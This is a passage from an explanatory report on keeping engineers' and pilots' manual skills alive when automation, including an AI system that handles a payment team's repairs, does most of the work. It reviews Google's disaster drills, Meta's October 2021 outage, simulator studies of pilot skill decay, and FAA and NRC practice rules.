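The failure may be an old outage that newer staff missed and older staff have forgotten, or a variation on something that has just broken. It may also be an imagined fault in a new feature, so that nobody in the room has an advantage. The payment team could take its scenarios from faults that the AI system repaired the week before, leaving out how it fixed them.

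The exercise gives engineers practice in deciding what to check, interpreting the answer and knowing when to call for help, but not in noticing the failure, picking out the important graph from dozens on a screen, or typing a command that might make things worse. By Bainbridge's reasoning, a verbal description is also a poor way to learn faults that show only as a change over time. But a Wheel of Misfortune takes few resources to run. If a team of eight played it 50 times a year, each member would act as an on-call engineer in about twelve sessions and could learn from watching the others.

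Robinson and colleagues recommend that participants in such exercises physically carry out the steps rather than describe them, and that an hour's scenario include 10 to 20 decisions that change what happens next. If the team takes a mail server offline, for example, nobody can send email for the rest of the exercise.

Google's search engineers deliberately damage a real group of servers every three months. They discuss which measurements might change, predict how the system will react, then gradually impair it and compare the result with their predictions. This reveals bugs and gives the whole team practice at reading graphs while the system is deteriorating. Google also regularly cuts the power to entire data-centre buildings, partly to keep technicians practised at shutting them down and restarting them.

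Another class is for people who never learned a system. Students hear that everyone who runs Google News has vanished on a cruise and that they must now keep the service going. Without help from its owners, they trace a request through Google's computers to learn how the service works. Afterwards, each student draws a diagram of part of the system they will look after and shows it to a senior engineer, who often learns something too because the system has changed. A new member of the payment team who had never repaired its system by hand could begin the same way.

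Google's training chapter states that no amount of hypothetical practice will fully prepare an engineer for on-call duty and that real outages always teach more. New engineers therefore also receive copies of real alerts and follow an experienced colleague through the repair before they take responsibility. This apprenticeship needs real failures for people to fix, and the payment team's AI system has removed most of them.

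### Meta's outage in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Meta, then still called Facebook, lost all its services for about six hours. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), published the next day, explains the cause. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the network of fibre-optic cables that connects its data centres around the world. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

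A second failure followed automatically. Smaller Facebook sites run the DNS servers that translate the company's domain names. If these servers cannot reach the data centres, they stop announcing their location to the rest of the internet, because this normally means that their own connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, they all stopped announcing their location at once, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

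Engineers could not get into the network they now had to repair, because both their usual route into the data centres and the separate backup network were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where they had to get through strict physical security and then work on hardware designed to be hard to modify. They could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after gaining this access.

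Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, so restarting everything at once could have caused a surge that damaged electrical systems. The rush of traffic could also have caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for such a restart in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or an entire region offline to test the infrastructure and software. It credits those drills with giving its staff the confidence and experience to bring services back gradually, and there were no further system-wide failures. But it had never run a drill in which the whole backbone went down.

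The outage suggests that a drill can prepare people for a different failure if both require the same stage of recovery. Engineers must restore power and traffic without causing a surge, whether they switched off one region on purpose or a faulty command disconnected every region. But a storm that removes one region presumably leaves the others running, along with the tools engineers use to fix things, so staff had little reason to practise getting into the network without those tools. It would be better to choose drills by listing what every recovery needs, such as access, communication and a safe restart, and taking each away in turn, than by listing possible causes. That way, Facebook would not have needed to foresee the faulty command to ask what would happen if engineers could not log in.

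Robinson and colleagues describe a DiRT exercise in which engineers tried to get into Google's networks with emergency credentials while the normal access system was unavailable. Security staff confirmed that this set off the right alert. In 2019, Google also used an earthquake test to examine how teams elsewhere would take control if the local team could not hand it over. When a faulty configuration change made many of Google's internal systems unavailable, its backup tools worked, but Google concluded that engineers needed to be more familiar with them.

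This is one outage at one company, and we cannot know how the restart would have gone without the storms. The drills tested both Facebook's software and its people, and may have improved the software as much as the people. Facebook does not say how long each stage took, so we also cannot tell how much time a rehearsal of the lost network would have saved. The company had an interest in praising its own preparation the day after an embarrassing failure, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the auditing tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add. A year later, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) announced a talk by a Meta engineer on the outage and the testing of recovery tools and procedures, but it contains no measurements of the staff either.

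### What the exercises measure

Nearly everything known about these exercises comes from the people who organized them or from their employers. These sources are open about the credit card, the lost revenue and the change they could not reverse, which makes their accounts easier to believe. But none of the accounts compares staff who took part with similar staff who did not.

The main figures count weaknesses in systems and procedures. A thousand issues may include a telephone line with too little capacity, an out-of-date document and an engineer who has forgotten how to trace a fault, and only the last concerns lost skill. Haney's measure of success is even less suited to judging whether drills preserve skill. He would suspect a test was too easy if staff handled every problem smoothly, but a manager trying to preserve their skills would hope for that result.

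Repeated tests come closer to measuring staff skill. The number of people who found the emergency plan rose from one to more than 100 between drills, and Krishnan says that problems which had caused serious failures two or three years earlier were now easy to resolve. However, Google had fixed systems in the meantime, and the staff were facing a problem that they or their colleagues had seen before, so the results do not show that they would be better at diagnosing a new one.

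Google's book describes two emergencies that offer the closest evidence on whether drills help staff handle a new problem. When the database test went wrong, the engineers did not follow the company's incident procedure, which was only a few weeks old and unfamiliar to many of them. About a year later, a bug in Google's automation sent all the machines at its small sites around the world to have their disks erased. The engineers switched off the automation, moved users' traffic to larger sites within an hour and divided into three groups to reinstall the machines, largely by hand. Most of the capacity was back within three days. This time the engineers followed the incident procedure quickly, which Google credits to its training.

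This is a real case of people taking over from a machine that had gone badly wrong, but it is weak evidence for drills. In the year between the two emergencies, Google improved the procedure, and its engineers presumably dealt with many ordinary incidents. The emergencies were also too different for anyone to compare how well people handled them.

Organizers have reason to prefer measuring systems over individual engineers. Allspaw says that when an engineer at Etsy runs a command that takes the site down, he gives another engineer the same information and asks what they would have done. Almost every time, the second engineer would have run the same command, so blaming the first would fix nothing. Krishnan found that departments that had looked for someone to blame after earlier failures were more reluctant to join DiRT. Engineers who expected a personal score might similarly avoid exercises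 or prepare only for the test.

A company could avoid this by measuring whole teams. Robinson and colleagues advise recording how long each stage of a response takes, but they publish no times. If a team faced an unfamiliar fault once a year without its automated tools, its times for noticing the fault, finding the cause and restoring service would show whether it was getting slower. Researchers do not seem to have run such tests either. Fossati and colleagues summarize earlier studies of chaos engineering, which cover its costs, tools for observing systems, ways to choose and automate experiments, and simulators. By their account, none of these studies tests responders before and after an exercise.

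Even good results from Google would be hard to apply to a team whose daily work an AI system has taken over. Krishnan says that what people do in an exercise differs little from what they do on any other day, so that they have nothing unusual to remember in a real emergency. Most of Google's operations teams were already testing their systems and training each other before DiRT existed, so the exercises added to skills that people used all the time. The payment engineers would be practicing skills they no longer use at work, and the exercises would have to maintain those skills almost alone.

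## Airline pilots tested without their automation

Nobody seems to have tested Google's engineers before and after a drill, but researchers have tested airline pilots with their automation switched off. Airlines train pilots in simulators that reproduce the cockpit of a particular aircraft, so researchers can turn off the autopilot or make an instrument give false readings without endangering anyone. Working pilots are also suitable subjects because most learned to fly by hand and have since spent much of their time supervising computers that do the flying.

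A pilot flying on instruments, without looking outside, has to scan the dials and move the controls to hold a course, height and speed. Researchers call this hand-eye skill. The pilot also needs cognitive skills to keep track of the aircraft's position, remember the next step and notice when a reading makes no sense. In the payment team, typing a familiar command resembles hand-eye skill, while suspecting that the queue is at fault takes cognitive skill.

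### Four months without practice

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, one for twice as long as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Both groups had forgotten enough of their procedures, which are set sequences of actions, for the loss to matter in practice. They could still control the aircraft well, although some measures of control had worsened by a statistically significant amount, but never by enough to matter in flight.

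*Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA by Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), describes a 1960 report on what appears to be the same experiment. After four hours in a classroom, 26 male undergraduates flew the same 50-minute simulated mission once a day for five or ten days. The researchers measured skill loss as the increase in procedural errors from the last day of training to the students' return, as a percentage of all possible errors. The loss averaged 16.5% for students with ten days of training and 20.1% for those with five. It was largest for procedures that students carried out when they did not have to fly at the same time (20.9% and 28.2%). For emergencies that came without warning, it was 16.7% and 20.0%.

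The students with ten days of training became significantly worse only at controlling airspeed. Those with five days also became somewhat worse at controlling altitude and bank (how far the aircraft tilts to one side). Both groups regained their old level of control within two to four sessions. The longer training did not reduce how much students forgot, but the students who had it started from a higher level and so still did better four months later.

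Casner and his co-authors, whose own experiment comes next, write that Mengelkoch's team trained "pilots to proficiency". That overstates the training of students who had about four or eight hours in a simulator, depending on their group. Mengelkoch's experiment is better evidence that skill at procedures fades faster than skill at controlling the aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how fast either skill fades in pilots with thousands of flying hours.

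Other early experiments had similar results. Gawron's *The Doing* (2019), a review of research on how people retain skills, describes a 1972 study in which people flew a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit. Their control of the vehicle worsened only moderately in the first three months without practice, but they performed procedures much worse after one month. In a 1973 study, 15 naval pilots made simulated landings on an aircraft carrier. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, but those who had not flown for two years did no worse than those who had stopped for one.

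For *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) trained 38 complete beginners to keep a simulated aircraft steady and retested them over the following six months. Their skill seemed to decline quickly at first and then more slowly, and they regained it faster than they had first learned it. She cautions that an accurate model of the decline would need more participants and gaps of up to several years before retesting.

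### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Airline pilots fly regularly, but a computer does most of the flying, and they may check its calculations or take over now and then. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects pilots' skills. Their participants were seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. These pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year.

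The researchers first tested hand-eye skill by having the pilots follow a programmed route in a simulator with three levels of help:

- The autopilot flew the aircraft.
- The pilot steered, while a flight director showed him which way to move the controls and an autothrottle set the engine power.
- The pilot steered and set the power from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director. Pilots call this flying on raw data.

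Each pilot flew the arrival, the descent towards the airport, at all three levels. At every level, a pilot received three assignments each for course, speed and altitude, so the group had 48 of each kind. The table gives the number of assignments the pilots missed.

| Arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
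| More than 10 knots off speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| More than 300 feet off altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences between the levels were not statistically significant. They were not significant on the approach either, when the pilots lined up with the runway by hand and made few errors. All 16 said they had practised raw-data flying thoroughly when they first trained, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skill gets somewhat rusty but stays mostly intact through years of automation if pilots learned it well at first.

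"Mostly intact" is a fair summary, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss. The pilots missed five altitudes when flying by hand, while the autopilot missed one, and a larger group might have shown that this difference was not due to chance. They also struggled on the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flying conditions, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the worse result under raw data, but its text lists it under the flight director.

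John Hansman, who directs a centre for air transport research at MIT, told Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) that a sample of 16 was reasonable because such simulator studies are expensive. Small differences are still hard to detect with a sample of that size.

### Finding the way without the computer

Pilots of a 747 normally enter the whole route into a flight management computer before departure, and the computer follows it and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Casner and colleagues had the pilots navigate without the computer, using VOR beacons, the radio transmitters on the ground that pilots used before such computers existed. The pilots had to tune in to a beacon, fly to it, and then set up the equipment for the next leg themselves. All 16 had once trained thoroughly with VOR beacons, but none still practised with them.

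Only one of the 16 pilots flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. The others could mostly work the equipment, since 15 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they made errors later. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and four did not set the final course to the runway. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing if they could not see the runway, three went below the lowest permitted altitude, and six did not fly the published heading as they climbed away.

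These pilots still knew how to use a VOR beacon, but they failed to keep consulting the chart, to work out where they were and to decide what had to happen next, tasks the computer had been doing for them. Mengelkoch's students, by contrast, forgot the steps themselves.

The test was also harder than a real flight in one respect. The copilot was working with the researchers and would carry out delegated tasks, but would not point out mistakes or suggest solutions. The pilots and a normal copilot would probably have caught some of the errors together. On-call engineers often have no such colleague to help them in the middle of the night.

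### When the instruments were wrong

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and his heading indicator pointed the wrong way, while the other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit still worked. Finally, a blockage made every airspeed reading false.

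| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| worked out what the fault was | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but their responses were much less reliable. All five pilots who did not compare their altimeter with the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who made the comparison.

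With the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 pilots checked other instruments and 15 worked out the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift. When the shaking first began, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added engine power. Half the pilots solved the problem within two warnings, while the other half set off between four and 13.

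Nearly all the pilots would have passed a drill on the airspeed failure that checked only whether they noticed and named the fault. They had trouble with the timing and the response. This is a reason for the payment team to continue an exercise until the engineer has restored the service, rather than stop when she identifies the queue as the problem.

False airspeed readings can also be fatal. In 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at night and at high altitude. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover before it hit the sea, killing everyone on board. The accident shows how little time a crew may have to work out which instruments to trust while flying the aircraft,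 though one accident is not enough to tell how much extra practice would have helped.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes while the pilots flew, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They answered with a number for the task at hand, other thoughts about the flight, or something unrelated to it. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers when the autopilot was flying, 11.7% when the pilots steered with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew on raw data.

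The pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in unrelated thoughts account for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. The link was stronger for the airspeed fault, with a correlation of 0.76 between unrelated thoughts over the whole session and the number of stall warnings. In the tests of hand-eye skill, the researchers found no such link with straying from course, speed or altitude.

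Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. Checking the computer's work would then be a form of practice, and teams that supervise an AI system attentively would preserve some skill without drills.

The data do not establish that active supervision preserves skill. The experimenters measured the pilots' thoughts over a few hours in the simulator, not over the years in which they would have lost the skill. A pilot whose mind wandered may have missed a step because he was not paying attention, not because he had lost the skill. Something else, such as tiredness, could also have caused both the wandering and the mistake. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train some pilots to supervise actively for a year or so, then compare their skills with those of pilots who had carried on as usual. Casner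 and colleagues call for further research on active monitoring, and they doubt whether people can keep their minds on an automated system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had the same doubt about plant operators.

### Pilots whose hand flying depended on recent practice

Other researchers have found more decay in hand-eye skill. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They had to follow radio beams towards a runway with one engine shut down and without an autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then break off the landing because of low cloud. Examiners judged that 78% of the pilots met the airline's desired standard and 22% were noticeably weaker but still tolerable. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and agreed with the first nearly every time.

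These pilots had all just passed the airline's annual licence check in the same simulator. That should have warmed them up, which makes the 22% more striking. It also shows that pilots who pass a periodic check can still vary widely in skill.

Ebbatson then compared flying performance with experience. Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance, but the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted some. That number ranged from none to ten and averaged three. Among pilots with the same total hours, those with more recent practice kept a steadier airspeed as they followed the beams (recent practice had a correlation of −0.436 with variation in speed) and tended to move the controls less. Hours spent in older aircraft with little automation were related to how pilots moved the controls in some parts of the flight, but not to how accurately the aircraft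 flew.

Ebbatson calculated 74 measures of performance, and 12 had a statistically significant link with recent practice. Chance alone would produce about four, so the pattern is probably real, but any single link could be due to chance. He also did not assign pilots to practise. Those who enjoy flying by hand, or are good at it, probably switch off the autopilot more often, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect.

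Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided part of this problem by comparing pilots whose jobs give them different amounts of practice. They randomly selected 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets and had them fly an approach on raw data. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they land much less often than short-haul pilots, however keen they are. The groups differed significantly in how far they strayed from the radio beams, and Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that lack of practice erodes fine control. Pilots do not end up on long-haul fleets by chance, but personal taste affects this comparison less than it does Ebbatson's.

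Airline pilots did even worse in another test of hand flying. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 of them flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. By contrast, 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. The payment team cannot rely on its engineers to know whether they need practice.

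### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off. Ebbatson measured how smoothly pilots held their speed, so he could detect a slight loss of precision even in a pilot who stayed well within those limits. Mengelkoch's students had losses that were statistically detectable but too small to matter in flight. Years of automation therefore seem to make hand flying less precise without destroying the skill, and the lost precision matters most when the task is hard, such as flying with one engine shut down.

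It is less certain that cognitive skills fade faster because of the kind of skill they are. In Casner's sample, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised with VOR beacons. Pilots may have done better at hand flying because they still did some of it. Mengelkoch's experiment is better evidence, because the students practised neither kind of skill for four months and still lost more of their procedures. But those students were beginners, and Gardlin and Sitterley warn that tracking and procedural tasks also differ in difficulty and in how closely their steps are connected, which may explain the difference in forgetting.

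The two skills can also fail together, when a slip in managing the automation leads to a situation that calls for precise hand flying. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in England, whose crew chose to fly by hand with the flight director on. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not tell them to descend. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The mistake was small and correctable, but the pilot could not hold a steady approach, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway.

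Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 military pilots. Some flew as their regular duty, while others did "proficiency flying", meaning flights to maintain their skills. The proficiency flyers had more deficiencies in every part of flying, from take-off to landing. They had the most deficiencies in tasks that required taking in information quickly while using the controls. Those who had done proficiency flying for two years or more performed worse than those who had done it for less time. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the study suggests that a small amount of regular practice at best slowed the loss of skill.

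The most recent paper on the subject, Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), proposes a training programme and calculates how often pilots should practise, but it contains no new tests of pilots. He assumes that skill falls by the same proportion every month and should not drop below 80% of its starting level. For cognitive skills he uses a decline of 30% in four months, which would bring a pilot to the 80% limit in about two and a half months. He credits the 30% decline to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot only once and report no such decline. The four-month period comes from Mengelkoch's experiment.

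Leonidov also counts 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight, and finds that 41 involved poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. He does not count these problems separately, so readers cannot tell from his figures whether hand-eye or cognitive skill was weaker.

### Rehearsed failures and unexpected ones

Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three faults no better than the other nine. With groups this small, only a large benefit would have shown up, and the pilots were reporting their training from memory. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a yearly drill preserves diagnostic skill.

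Casner and colleagues suggest that the training covers only a few familiar failures. They cite an earlier experiment, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), in which Casner, Geven and Williams compared how Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies presented as they are in airline training with how they handled unexpected ones. The pilots responded well and similarly when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. Their training had only partly prepared them for a real emergency.

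This also applies to drills in other fields. If a team always holds its exercise on a Thursday morning and always begins with a failed server, its engineers may become very good at that exercise. Their times will improve each quarter, and their manager will see this as evidence of recovery skill, but most of the improvement would disappear if they faced an unfamiliar fault at night. Google's organizers make their drills less predictable by concealing the exact time, though staff still know roughly when to expect trouble.

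Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). In a simulator, one group of pilots practised predictable scenarios that changed little, and another practised unpredictable, varied ones. The researchers then surprised both groups with a new problem, and the pilots with varied training were better at applying what they had practised. This supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, but the study tested whether training carries over to a new problem, not how long the benefit lasts.

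Varied practice has a drawback when practice time is short. Gardlin and Sitterley cite an earlier review, which concluded that people retain a particular task best if they practise exactly that task, but that general training works better when there is more of it and the task is uncertain. The studies it reviewed covered only short gaps between training and test. It would be reasonable to rehearse the few responses that must be immediate, such as stopping an AI system that is doing damage, in the same way every time until they are automatic. The rest of the practice should vary, because nobody knows in advance which fault will occur.

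Some of this practice can be done with simple materials. In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, another report for NASA, Sitterley (1974) tested experienced pilots on landing a simulated space vehicle after four months without flying. Gawron reports that the group that rehearsed with static material rather than a moving display had no crash landings and no significant loss of skill. Casner and colleagues think that computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain skills such as navigation and diagnosis. If so, the payment team would not need to break its live system every week, because it could add recorded graphs and logs from many different faults to an exercise like the Wheel of Misfortune.

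The team would have to add surprise and some false evidence, such as an incorrect report from the AI system. Casner's pilots knew how to read an altimeter and noticed that something was wrong, but five of them never looked at the other altimeters.

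## Practice required by rule: airline pilots and reactor operators

None of the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's experiment still practised navigating without the flight computer. People easily stop practising skills they rarely need, so regulators in aviation and nuclear power require some practice by law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, requires a little and recommends much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires more of reactor operators than the FAA does of pilots, and makes them pass a test every year.

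### What airline pilots must do

An airline captain or first officer must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This recency requirement is in the *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from at least 1978. Pilots may make all three in an approved simulator. The section does not require them to fly without the flight director or autothrottle, and it does not cover flying between takeoff and landing.

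Short-haul pilots usually meet the requirement within a few days of normal flying. It matters more to relief pilots on long flights, who take over while their colleagues rest and may seldom land the aircraft. According to FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, these pilots have always made up their landings in the simulator. During the pandemic, airlines sent many domestic pilots there too.

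Pilots who miss the minimum have to make their three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. On one takeoff they must handle a simulated failure of the most critical engine. On one landing they must follow radio beams towards the runway in the poorest conditions in which the airline may land. If they use a simulator, a qualified person must sit in every required crew seat, and nobody may save time by moving the simulated aircraft back to the start of an approach. The check pilot may ask for more manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. Lapsed pilots therefore have to practise handling a failure, which pilots who kept up the minimum may not have done during their three takeoffs and landings.

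Pilots must also practise emergencies in an advanced simulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* section calls this extended envelope training, because it takes the aircraft to the edge of normal flight and beyond. Every 24 months, each pilot must do the following:

- Fly by hand at a speed just above a stall.
- Fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings.
- Fly a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments.
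- Recover from an upset, an unsafe condition that could end in loss of control.
- Recover from a full stall with an instructor's guidance.

If the aircraft has a stick pusher, which pushes the nose down when a stall threatens, pilots must also experience it in action. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing. The FAA published these requirements in 2013 and gave airlines about five years to comply.

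Casner and colleagues had found pilots weak at handling false airspeed readings, so the subject is well chosen. But pilots get little practice, because almost two years could pass between sessions. A pilot who knows the session will cover false airspeed also does not have to work out why the readings disagree. As of July 2026, the FAA had not amended either section since June 2024.

### What the FAA only recommends

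Pilots could get far more practice on ordinary flights, but the FAA relies on advice rather than a rule to encourage it. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an FAA safety alert to airlines, reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, mainly during the climb and descent, because the advice excluded the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet above one another and crews rely on the autopilot to hold altitude.

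A second FAA alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), gave more detailed advice. It recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally, and perhaps whole flights where practicable and permitted. It also recommended that pilots practise with every approved combination of aids, including none. The captain should decide each time whether conditions are suitable, based on the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, the crew's experience and state of mind, and any fault in the aircraft.

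The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats most of this advice. It adds that airline policies that rely too heavily on automation may make pilots lose manual skills, and that airlines should arrange regular time at the controls for relief pilots. Pilots know many of the compulsory hand-flown exercises well, such as an approach on one engine, and the FAA cautions that these "may not measure the true underlying skill level" outside the exercise. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

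The circular also states that accident and incident reports link pilots' manual flying errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills. Casner's experiment found the same weakness. Flying by hand with the flight director on does little to correct it, because the pilot only has to follow the flight director's cues.

The FAA lists the circular as active, but the circular states that it does not have the force of law. An airline could apparently meet the 90-day requirement and complete the simulator training even if its pilots switched on the autopilot soon after every takeoff and left it on until just before landing.

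The position outside the United States looks similar, at least in the relevant documents. The 2017 alert refers airlines to a 2013 bulletin of non-binding recommendations on manual flying from Europe's aviation safety agency. In *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, the United States invited other countries to consider the draft circular but did not ask them to adopt it. Under ICAO guidance for Africa, airlines are to train pilots in a simulator on the same hand-flown manoeuvres that the FAA requires, including slow flight and unreliable airspeed. So the simulator exercises have spread as requirements, while hand flying on ordinary flights has mostly remained a recommendation.

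### Why the FAA warns against quotas

The 2017 alert advises airlines against quotas for hand flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence", and in 2022 the FAA tightened this to validated evidence. The FAA doesn't explain this further, but its other advice suggests a reason. The captain is supposed to judge whether each flight is suitable for hand flying, and a quota is a reason to approve an unsuitable one. A pilot who is three hours short on the 29th of the month may switch off the autopilot in heavy traffic or at the end of a tiring day. The FAA also advises against blanket rules such as always flying by hand in clear daytime weather.

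There is also no good evidence for any particular number of hours. Ebbatson, and Haslbeck and Hoermann, found that pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely by hand, but neither study established how much practice was enough. Counting hours also reveals little about what a pilot practised. Four-fifths of the pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation study said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When tested on basic instruments alone, the group averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, depending on the manoeuvre, but the FAA's standard required a 4. They may well have been flying by hand with the flight director on, which would count towards a quota just as much as flying on raw data.

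The FAA's requirement of three takeoffs and landings in 90 days is also a quota, and there is no evidence in the regulation for either number. But it is easier to defend than ten hours a month. Every flight includes a takeoff and a landing, so pilots can meet the requirement without taking any extra risk, and those who fall short can use a simulator.

### The audit that could not find out how often pilots fly by hand

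After members of Congress asked how well the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, whose office audits the agency, examined whether airlines act on such advice. The lawmakers' concern followed accidents such as the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco, where the crew had misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow. For the resulting report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), auditors interviewed managers at nine airlines chosen at random from 81, and pilots at eight of the nine.

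The auditors found that three years after the first safety alert, the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether they were doing so more often. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said that nobody had checked the figure across the industry. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

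Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy resembles the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so pilots who followed it could get little or no practice at hand flying.

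Pilots did not necessarily make up for this in the simulator. None of the nine airlines' initial training programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually. One airline stressed hand flying for first officers, who usually have less experience than captains, while another encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots being evaluated "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA allowed various levels of automation in these evaluations, so a pilot could pass without showing much manual flying skill.

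The auditors found a similar gap in training for monitoring, which means watching the aircraft, the automation and the other pilot closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said the only way they knew to assess it was to listen for the statements pilots make aloud when they take an action or notice a change. The auditors mentioned a better method, measuring whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a drift off course.

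The FAA agreed with the auditors that it should develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to keep their manual skills, but replied that the training it had added in 2013 already met this need. The auditors objected that the agency had not explained how it knew this training would be sufficient. They had also asked for ways to measure monitoring skill. The FAA did not want to base training on such measurements and offered to define pilots' monitoring duties instead. The auditors left both recommendations open.

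Nine airlines are a small sample, and several were small operators, so two airlines out of nine may not represent two pilots out of nine. The compulsory hand-flown simulator exercises have also taken effect since then, but they do not measure how often pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA later drew up a 20-minute survey to ask 324 respondents what operators had done about the 2017 alert, but its results do not seem to have been published. Flight data would measure hand flying better than a survey because it can show when the autopilot was off, and two of the audited airlines were already looking at such data. The payment team could track manual repairs even more easily, since its logs would show whether a person or the AI system had made each one.

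### What reactor operators must do

The rules for US reactor operators are much stricter. Under the *Operators' Licenses* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every quarter to keep active status. The operator must hold a crew position that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague does not count. Full-time shift workers meet the minimum within weeks, so it mostly affects licensed people whose main job is elsewhere, such as managers and instructors.

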